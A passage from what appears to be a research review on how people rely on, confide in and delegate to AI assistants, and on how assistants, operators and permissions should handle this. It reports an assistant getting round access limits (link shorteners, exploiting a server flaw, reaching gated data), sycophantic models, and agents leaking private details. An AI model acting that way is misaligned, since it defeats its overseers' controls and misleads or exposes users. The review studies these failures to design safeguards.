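| Delegation | Do errands alone, approve each step or let the agent act | How likely is it to do only what you asked? | Let it act where that costs less than doing the errand oneself |

The *trust game* is an existing behavioural measure in which a player sends money to a partner, who decides how much to return. Everett and colleagues describe versions with an AI as the partner, but note that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do. The game also can't separate the three behaviours, since sending money involves neither advice nor secrets. Tasks that resemble ordinary use are more informative.

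The attitude questions help to explain a change in behaviour. If people disclose more and think their data is safer, they probably trust the assistant or its operator more. If they don't think their data is safer, the assistant may just have asked more questions. But the attitude questions cannot replace the tasks. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the effect of memory on disclosure showed up in people's messages but not in their self-reports.

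The standard is easiest to set for reliance, because the evaluator knows which advice is wrong. For delegation, the evaluator can set it by weighing the cost of errors against the benefit to the user. For the patient whose assistant gets 2% of orders wrong, errors cost £1 more per order when the assistant orders alone, so letting it do so is worthwhile if that saves her more than £1 worth of time and trouble. An action that harms someone else, such as sending a colleague's file to the wrong person, needs a stricter standard because the harm does not fall on the user.

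Disclosure is the hardest to measure, because people reasonably differ in how much privacy they want. An evaluator could let participants set the standard. After the task, the evaluator would explain how long the company keeps conversations and who can read them, then offer to delete any details the participant chose. The deleted details would count as too much disclosure. Some participants will delete everything because they lose nothing by it, so the method is better for comparing two versions of an assistant than for judging one. To find too little disclosure, the evaluator could ask participants what they had left out and check whether it would have improved the answer.

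Each behaviour then has two error rates, one for too much and one for too little. With invented figures, a report on the warmer persona might look like this:

| | Too little: before → after | Too much: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Right advice rejected: 40% → 40% | Wrong advice accepted: 30% → 30% |
| Disclosure | Useful details withheld: 30% → 25% | Details later taken back: 20% → 45% |
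| Delegation | Safe errands kept: 50% → 50% | Risky errands handed over: 10% → 10% |

The company can see at once that people gave a few more useful details with the persona, and that the share of details they regretted giving more than doubled.

A composite score is still useful for some purposes, such as forecasting subscriptions, where a company can weight the separate scores using data on who subscribed. Those weights may not carry over to another product. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which perceived performance was the better indicator of trust in some, such as Google Maps, and perceived morality in others, such as autonomous drones that kill.

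A composite score is unsuitable for deciding whether an assistant is safe to release, because the lowest individual score matters most for that decision. An assistant that deserves 6 out of 7 for accuracy, 6 for data protection and 1 for its conduct as an agent may still empty someone's bank account, despite a respectable average of 4.3.

### Findings that would favour a single score

The case for three scores would be weaker if reliance, disclosure and delegation correlated at 0.90 or more after correction for measurement error, in tasks where people could delegate without disclosing anything. It would also be weaker if changing an assistant's accuracy, data protection or warmth affected the three behaviours in the same proportions each time, as it should if a single level of trust lies behind them. Separate scores would also be harder to justify if they were no better than their average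 at predicting which users later followed bad advice, regretted a disclosure or had to undo an agent's mistake.

The results might favour two scores instead of three. Reliance and delegation are the likeliest pair to merge, since Gillespie's inventory already combines them.

Even if everyone who relied more on an assistant also disclosed and delegated more, in exact proportion, so that one score described all three behaviours, that score would not be enough to judge whether their trust was well calibrated. If the assistant gave excellent advice but its operator sold the transcripts, users who relied on it as much as they should would be telling it far too much. A single score could show whether trust was deserved only if accuracy, data protection and obedience to instructions also rose and fell together from one assistant to the next. Evaluators could check this by rating a few dozen assistants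 on all three, without asking users anything.

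## How an assistant should respond to reliance

Users should follow an assistant when it is right and check it when it may be wrong. They can't achieve this by raising or lowering their trust equally on every question. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 70 of them and the user on 30. If the user accepts the assistant's answer 60% of the time, regardless of who is right, they get 42 right answers from the assistant and 12 from keeping their own, for a total of 54.

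A friendlier tone might lead the user to accept the assistant's answer 80% of the time. They would then get 62 right, but would accept 24 wrong answers instead of 18. A stern warning might lower the rate to 40%, so that they accept only 12 wrong answers but get only 46 right. If users change only their overall trust, they can get at most 70 right, by copying the assistant every time. A user who accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice gets 84 right (63 + 21). A response to reliance should therefore widen the gap between those two rates.

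### Stating uncertainty

People decide whether to follow advice partly by comparing it with their own judgment, so knowing how sure the assistant is should help them. This only works if the assistant's stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right, and if people understand what it is unsure about.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. About 400 people answered difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or as a hint that argued for an answer without stating it. The advice was wrong about half the time.

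| Advice | Gave way to right advice | Gave way to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| As a hint | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting made people accept wrong advice less often, but they seem to have accepted right advice less often too, although that drop was not statistically significant. If both figures are accurate, highlighting would do more harm than good with an assistant that is usually right. In 100 disagreements where the assistant was right 90 times, users would lose about 13 right answers and avoid about two wrong ones. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

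The highlighting method may be partly to blame. It marked words the model had given a low probability, below about 37% for red and 61% for pink. A model can split its probability between "roughly" and "about" while giving a high probability to the number that follows, so a red word doesn't necessarily mean a doubtful claim. A plain statement such as "I'm not sure this applies to the slow-release version" would tell a patient what to check.

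Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04). This evidence is weak because the study made 12 such comparisons and none of the three methods improved the ratio when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. The researchers also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it, as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

### Sources and explanations

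Citing a source lets users check an answer against something other than the assistant. An explanation might let them spot a mistake in the reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the two effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last two columns of the table show how many questions people would get right with assistants of different accuracy, calculated from these results.

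| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's score if Theta is right 50% of the time | People's score if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But explanations may still be worth giving. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would do best with both, because the explanations would help them accept many right answers and mislead them only occasionally. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant as they treated Theta, which they might not.

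People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, about half. An assistant that checked its explanations for such contradictions could correct the answer or point out the problem. If it only hid the contradiction, users would lose one of their few clues that the answer is wrong.

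Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Sources raised people's confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Kim and colleagues chose links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but an assistant citing a page that doesn't support its answer could still raise users' confidence without giving them a way to catch the error.

### Making the user answer first

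People who write down their own answer before seeing the assistant's can compare the two. Having to think first may also stop them from accepting the advice out of habit. Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but Spillner and colleagues found that it increased acceptance.

Committing to an answer first may also make people less willing to change it. This might explain why the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who rated each picture before seeing the AI's advice, rarely accepted its useful corrections. However, the study had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

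Hints also make users do some of the thinking. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who received hints gave way to wrong advice on the logic questions much less often. On the bean-estimation task, they had to finish the calculation themselves, and the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as people who saw it in full. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a student who wants to learn to estimate, but a patient who needs to know tonight whether two drugs are safe together should get a direct answer.

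### Risk messages in health questions

An assistant might help a patient know which mistakes to look for by describing a failure that is likely in the task at hand. A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't provide that information.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this idea with 500 US adults. One group read sample health conversations with only the general notice below them. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of the groups also read about how language models work.

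Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the notice, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how the models work had no clear further effect.

The cards did not significantly change people's confidence about deciding when to rely on AI (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without), although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to increase it. Many participants wrote that they would be more careful, but few said what they would check or how. One thought the risks made AI "useless or require a structured way of using it".

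People became less willing to act on the assistant's advice and less willing to tell it about their health. A general fall in trust would explain both changes, but so would two separate effects, because the cards covered privacy as well as accuracy.

The cards reduced people's preference for AI over a search engine when they had a medical question or needed help living with a condition, but not when they wanted company. People who knew least about language models trusted them most at first, and their trust fell furthest, so the cards may have corrected some overtrust. Only people who knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on it, which suggests that the others needed advice on what to do.

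Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone relied on AI more appropriately. Confidence is a poor substitute for that measure, since the people who knew least were also the most confident before they saw any cards. Reading about a series of failures just before a trust questionnaire may also lower ratings briefly without changing what people do later. A message might be more useful if it appeared only when the risk arose and included a step the user could take. When a patient asks about two drugs, the assistant could say that it doesn't know her dose or her kidney function, and that a pharmacist can check both.

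### Adapting to the user's trust

A warning may help a user who trusts too much but harm one who trusts too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore built an assistant that changes its behaviour according to how much the user trusts it at that moment.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed made-up patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was correct about 71% of the time in most experiments. In one version for laypeople, it was overconfident and correct only 64% of the time.

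The first experiment tested whether doctors' trust in the AI affected their next decision. Where they had initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The doctors saw an accurate confidence figure with every diagnosis, but that was not enough to prevent these errors.

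Srinivasan and Thomason found a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer. The correlations of about 0.25 in earlier studies are not directly comparable, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by level of trust and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They also asked about trust just before each decision, whereas the earlier studies asked once at the end.

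The adaptive assistant followed two rules:

- If trust was below 5, it added a few sentences supporting its answer.
- If trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

When the assistant added supporting sentences, participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could give a final answer.

When people's trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of right answers by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. People made better decisions when the assistant did both than when it did only one.

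The timing of explanations seems to have mattered as well as their content. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation every time made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who never saw one. Reasons for doubt were also less useful when they appeared with every answer, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried slowing people down without telling them anything new. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they were forced to pause for ten seconds at moments of high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown at moments of low trust, did not help. The message was also false, because the AI was doing no extra thinking, so an assistant should not use it even if it worked.

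The AI in these experiments was simulated, so the researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, final accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. People rejected fewer right answers when trust was low (44.4% instead of 65.1%) and accepted fewer wrong ones when trust was high (42.4% instead of 56.4%).

These gains are encouraging but uncertain. The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the main comparisons cover only the moments when trust was low or high. The explanations may have changed who reached those moments, which would make the groups less comparable. High trust is also sometimes justified. If an assistant is far more accurate than its user, giving the user reasons for doubt could lead them to reject a good answer.

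A more basic objection is that the assistant has to know how much the user trusts it. In the experiments, users reported their trust after every problem, which few people would put up with in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported. None of the methods was good at spotting moments of low or high trust, scoring at most 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimates also used the right answer to each problem, which a patient asking about her medicine doesn't have.

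An assistant that became better at estimating when someone is inclined to believe it could use that knowledge to sell them something. Srinivasan and Thomason say developers should tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Users could also decide for themselves when to request the best case against an answer, for instance by pressing a button. The assistant would then not have to guess how much they trust it, but the people who trust it most may be the least likely to press the button.

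### Flattering assistants

Developers who judge an assistant by its users' ratings may reward it for agreeing with users. Researchers call excessive agreement or praise *sycophancy*. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

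Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. The AI either took their side or criticised them. The people it sided with gave it 8–9% higher trust ratings and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. Both groups were about equally likely to describe the AI as objective or fair.

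The critical AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not a neutral comparison. Some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking harsh judgment.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary assistant. They gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how often it gave the right answer after a user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. Separately, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day week with one of the four versions.

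| Version | Right answers under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Highest average trust and satisfaction |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

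Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The four versions were about equally accurate when nobody pressed them, so they differed only in how consistently they kept to what they knew under pressure. The users rating them were discussing opinions, not facts, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. It does show that a company could lower its ratings by making an assistant keep its position when users disagree. Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone, and disagreeing more warmly might close some of the gap.

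The more flattering version did not earn more trust than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users so often. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

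The harm to reliance is clearest in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, who asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. Students relied on the two about equally often. But they relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the other, and the programs they fixed with the agreeable one performed worse. They rated the chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The sample is small, but each student used both chatbots, so the result does not depend on one group being more able.

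*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines how an AI can mislead even a careful thinker by picking examples that fit the user's theory instead of examples that reflect the world. Suppose a patient suspects that her new pill causes headaches, and the assistant tells her about five people who had headaches after taking it. If she considers each story twice as likely under her theory as otherwise, the five together multiply the odds in its favour by 2⁵, or 32. But the assistant would have found five such stories whether or not the pill was to blame, so they should hardly have changed her confidence. Her reasoning is sound except that she doesn't know how the assistant chose the evidence. An assistant can prevent this by also looking for and reporting cases that count against the user's theory.

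### Reliance that people would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can then simply supply it. But if they have said they want to improve their programming, supplying it could work against them. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while also caring that they have other people to turn to.

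Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. In its research on how AI can weaken people's control over their own lives, Anthropic lists dependency among the factors that can worsen other harms. It distinguishes someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who hands over all their decisions.

OpenAI addresses dependence in its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, by saying that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent with the product that does the user no good. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that an earlier version also had rules against sycophancy and in favour of expressing uncertainty. A rule about what the company optimises for could prevent a repeat of the thumbs-up episode, but it gives the model less guidance on what to do when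 a user starts to rely on it too heavily.

Asking whether users would endorse their reliance reveals a problem that measures of appropriate reliance miss. A student who copies 20 correct answers from an assistant gets a perfect score on those measures, because the student followed it only when it was right. But a student who wanted to learn the subject would not endorse copying the answers. The graduate student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* who admitted to overusing AI was complaining about dependence, not wrong answers.

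Endorsement alone is not enough either. The students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues would probably have approved of relying on the agreeable chatbot, because they did not know it was misleading them. A fairer test is whether people would still approve if they knew how accurate the assistant was and why it answered as it did. A patient who learns that the assistant checked her two drugs against a reliable database can keep relying on it, but if she learns that it called them safe because she sounded keen to take them, she would wish she had asked someone else.

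An assistant cannot run that test on every user, but it can often ask what the user wants. For example, it could ask a student with a homework problem whether they want a hint or a full solution. If they choose the solution, the assistant should give it, since people can have good reasons for not wanting a lesson.

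## How an assistant should respond to disclosure and delegation

The information a user discloses and the permissions she delegates remain after the conversation ends. The patient's remark about her addiction may be stored on a server for years, and an assistant with permission to use her bank card keeps that permission until somebody withdraws it.

An assistant should take only the information and authority a task needs, and keep them only as long as the task needs them. Law and engineering each have a version of this principle. The European Union's data protection law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a rule known as *data minimisation*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the *principle of least privilege*, under which a program should have only the permissions it needs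 to do its job.

To order the patient's medicine, an assistant needs her prescription, an address and a way to pay once, but not access to her inbox or permanent use of her card. The pharmacy can fill the order without knowing about her addiction, though a pharmacist checking for drug interactions might need to know.

### When taking less does harm

The legal rule requires data to be adequate as well as limited, but people often forget about adequacy. An assistant that doesn't know about a person's addiction may call a habit-forming drug safe. Patients already withhold a lot of useful information from clinicians. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 4,500 US adults in two online samples. In one sample 61% had kept something relevant from a clinician, and in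 the other 81% had. Much of what they withheld was fairly mild, such as disagreement with a recommendation, but a common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured.

The advice to share "no more than the task needs" only helps someone who knows what the task needs. The patient doesn't know which parts of her history affect the answer. The assistant is better placed to know, so it should ask for the missing fact and explain why it matters.

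An assistant can often help without knowing the full details of a user's situation. "I need to avoid anything habit-forming" gives it most of what it needs without the story of the addiction. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025), Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li searched for the least personal information that would still let a model answer well. They could remove 85.7% of the sensitive details from prompts to GPT-5 without spoiling its answers, but only 19.3% for a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. So most of what people tell a capable assistant may be unnecessary. But models were poor at predicting which details could be removed, and tended to keep a vaguer version of something they could have dropped.

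Authority can also be too narrow. Permission to act should usually include permission to undo the action. An agent that can place an order but not cancel it might notice that it has bought three months' supply instead of one and be unable to correct the mistake.

### Asking, warning and redacting

The simplest way for an assistant to limit disclosure is not to ask for personal information, since people in the trial by Zhan and colleagues mostly revealed little unless a chatbot asked. An assistant that does need to ask can make it easy to refuse by saying that the question is optional and explaining what the answer would change.

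A warning has to appear before the user sends a message, since afterwards the operator already has it. Evidence from web browsers suggests that people heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. For warnings about faulty security certificates, they clicked through 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox remembered the exceptions users had made, so they saw fewer repeats. Users would probably click through a privacy warning that appeared with every health question, as they did with most of Chrome's certificate warnings.

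A useful warning would also suggest removing the patient's name and date of birth, which identify her but don't affect the answer about the two drugs. It would keep the mention of the addiction, because that may change the answer.

Software on the user's own device can help remove personal details from a message before it reaches the operator. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that finds these details in a draft and offers to replace them with placeholders or less specific wording. It helped the 12 people who tried it cut unnecessary disclosure. They liked a version that used a small model, Llama 3 8B, about as much as one that used GPT-4o. That matters because a small model can run locally, whereas sending the message to another company's server for redaction would disclose the details the user wanted to protect. A study of 12 people is too small to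 show how often users would miss something or how soon they would tire of reviewing suggestions.

Redaction protects a user less when she is logged in, because the operator can connect the message to her account even if it doesn't contain her name. It mainly protects her from people who later get hold of the text alone.

### Memory and warmth

An assistant with memory may use a remark made for one purpose for any other purpose. The patient might be glad if it remembered her addiction the next time she asked about a painkiller, but appalled if it mentioned the addiction while she was drafting a job application with a colleague looking on.

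Microsoft's guidelines for designing AI systems recommend letting users set what a system monitors and how it behaves. For memory, this would mean showing users what the assistant has stored and letting them correct or delete it. Users should also be able to limit a fact to one subject, so that health details come up only in conversations about health. Giving stored facts an expiry date would help people who never open the settings.

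One drawback of these controls is that a patient who deletes her addiction from the assistant's memory may forget, a year later, that the assistant no longer takes it into account. The assistant could remind her that it is answering without her medical history, even if it doesn't know what she removed. Deleting something from memory may leave the original conversation on the server, so the button's label should make clear which of the two it deletes.

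An assistant can reply kindly to someone who has just described a relapse, but it should not use kindness to get more information than the task requires, as the sympathetic chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues did with their reassurances of confidentiality. A reasonable test is whether the assistant would have a reason to ask the same question in a neutral tone. In a conversation about tablets, it can ask "How long ago did you stop?" if the answer affects which drug is safe. It should not ask "That must have been so lonely, what was going on at home?", although that might be a good question if the user had come to talk about loneliness.

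Asking only what the task requires is a harder rule to apply when users want company, because the conversation is the task and almost any question serves it. The best an assistant can do may be to let the user choose how personal the conversation gets and not reward each disclosure with more intimacy.

### What only the operator can promise

An assistant can avoid asking for personal information, leave a private detail out of an email, and tell a user that she doesn't need to give her name. But the company decides whether to store her words, train on them or sell them, whatever a chatbot promises, as users of Character.AI found out.

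A statement from the company carries more weight than one from its chatbot, especially when it is part of a contract. Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models on customer data without explicit consent, and its data protection addendum and product terms govern how it handles that data. A business that buys the service can sue if Microsoft breaks those terms, a remedy that a chatbot's statement doesn't provide.

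Companies can also change their terms. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. A court can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but anyone who had confided in ChatGPT over the summer believing they could erase the conversation later was mistaken. The model was not at fault, and OpenAI was not mainly at fault.

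So if the patient asks whether her secret is safe, the assistant should say that it doesn't control storage, give the operator's current policy if it has it, and mention that she can ask about the drugs without identifying herself. It should not answer "I won't tell anyone", even though that would be more comforting and some people will say less without it. The safest course for an operator is to collect less, because nobody can sell, leak or subpoena data it never collected.

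### Whether agents can keep a confidence

An agent that can send messages may pass a secret to the wrong person even if the operator's servers are secure. Researchers test this by giving an agent private information and a task, then checking what it shares. Most of these tests draw on contextual integrity, so they measure whether the information suits the recipient and the purpose.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their actions. A model might correctly answer that it would be wrong to tell an employer about a colleague's illness, then mention the illness in an email to that employer. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%. Testing the models only with questions would have made them look much better at protecting privacy.

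*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of websites, with tasks such as shopping or posting to a forum. Each task came with some details that the agent needed and some that it didn't. Agents built on GPT, Llama and Claude models all sometimes used unnecessary private details, even though no attacker was trying to trick them. Telling the agents to reason about which details the task required reduced these leaks.

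A personal assistant also accumulates facts over months. For *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues invented users with more than 100 personal details each and had models write messages for them. Each detail was appropriate to share for some tasks and inappropriate for others, so a model couldn't do well by revealing everything or nothing. The worst model leaked up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. When models leaked less, it was often because they also left out details the recipient needed.

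GPT-5 looked nearly perfect on a single task, where it wrongly revealed 0.1% of details. After 40 tasks the share it had revealed at least once was 9.6%, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. If each task carried the same independent risk, *p*, the total after 40 tasks would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.096, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0025

An assistant with a 0.25% chance of revealing each secret per task would reveal about a tenth of someone's secrets over 40 tasks. An evaluation of an assistant with a long memory needs to follow it over many tasks, because a test of one email will miss most of this risk.

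All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well leak less. The scores also depend on a judgment about which disclosures are inappropriate, and people disagree about that. But however inappropriate disclosure is defined, the same model revealed different details each time it was given the same prompt, so users can't predict what such an assistant will reveal from its past behavior.

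The more dependable protection is to withhold the detail from the agent that sends the message. For example, an assistant that answers medical questions can give a separate ordering agent only the drug's name and dose, without telling it about the user's addiction.

### Permissions that hold

The same reasoning applies to authority. A payment code limited to £40 caps spending even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction not to spend more. For the patient's order, the permission might cover only one pharmacy, one drug, one payment and one day. It would also stop the agent from reading old messages from her clinic, so that hidden instructions in a web page or email couldn't trick it into forwarding them.

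Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives a reason not to rely on instructions alone. During tests and internal work, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

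Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported that summer. The examples show that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the job, but they were selected, so they can't show how often an ordinary user's agent would do something similar. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, so even a technical limit needs testing by someone trying to get past it. Anthropic responded by narrowing the permission itself, cutting off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

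### Plans, confirmations and approval fatigue

Narrow permissions can't protect the user in every case, because sometimes the risky step is the task. For example, an agent can't email a professor unless the user lets it send email. In such cases, the user has to judge the action itself.

Approving a plan lets people object to the whole approach before any harm is done, and users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions. But a plan is a prediction, so the patient may approve "order the drug from the nearest pharmacy" and not learn until later that the nearest pharmacy had only a different strength. The 248-person study by He and colleagues also found that plausible plans misled people about agents that were going wrong. Plan approval is best for settling what the agent is supposed to do, and the agent should ask for separate confirmation before any step that can't be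 undone.

People stop reading confirmations. This was already a problem on phones long before agents. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found in both a survey and a laboratory study that 17% of people paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

Anthropic's paid testers, too, refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests in a session grew. The obvious remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that running Claude Code inside a *sandbox*, which limits it to certain files and websites, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. A session with 60 requests would then have about 10, so the user would never reach the point where hardly anyone refuses.

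But even at their most alert, early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. It also matters what a person adds to an automatic check. The one that Anthropic now uses let through 11% of the same commands. If a person then reviewed those, and stopped 13.6% of them as the testers did overall, the share still getting through would be:

0.11 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.095, or 9.5%

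The human review removes only another 1.5 percentage points, assuming that people and software miss different things. They may well miss the same harmless-looking commands.

Confirmations are still useful, especially for questions that only the user can answer. The testers were judging technical commands in somebody else's project, but the patient knows better than any software whether she wanted one month's supply or three, and whether the pharmacist should hear about the addiction. The agent should put such questions in the terms she cares about. It should ask "Send this message, which mentions your past addiction, to Hill Street Pharmacy?" rather than "Allow access to messaging?", so that she can see what she might object to.

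### Records and stopping

A user who doesn't approve each step needs to be able to stop the agent partway and to see afterwards what it did. A log should list each action, when the agent took it, and under which permission, so that the user can find a wrong pharmacy order, for example, while she can still return it. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, since an agent that misunderstood what it did could also summarize it wrongly.

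A complete log of the agent's messages conflicts with data minimisation because it copies everything private in them. A compromise is to keep the list of actions for a long time, but keep the messages' contents only until the user can no longer reverse the action. The contents could also stay on the user's device.

When a user tells an agent to stop partway through a task, it should immediately stop taking new steps, tell her what is half done and offer to reverse it. For example, if the agent has paid for an order but not yet entered the delivery address, halting without telling her would leave her with a paid order that can't be delivered. The agent should not finish or undo anything without her approval. Standing permissions also need an end date, because people who would never renew an agent's access to their bank card may leave it in place for years if nothing prompts them to check.

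### Developers' rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each written rules for their models that partly address disclosure and delegation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It also prohibits Claude from helping a business that deploys it collect users' data illegally, even if the business instructs it to. It calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard.

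Claude got around a limit in several of the cases in the October report, which is another reason to build limits into the tools.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. This rule mostly protects other people from the user, and does less for a user who has told the assistant too much about herself. The Spec also requires an agent to keep within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers the goals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause, such as spending money. The scope must include a time limit or other condition at which the agent stops unless the user extends it. This applies the principle of least privilege to time, and would suit the patient's order well.

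Microsoft opened its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to public consultation on 14 September 2026. The draft runs to 37 pages and aims to keep humans in meaningful control, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its rules on delegation are the most specific of the three, as Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, sets them out:

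- The model gets the minimum privilege it needs for access to a system.
- It shows the user operations with lasting effects before it runs them.
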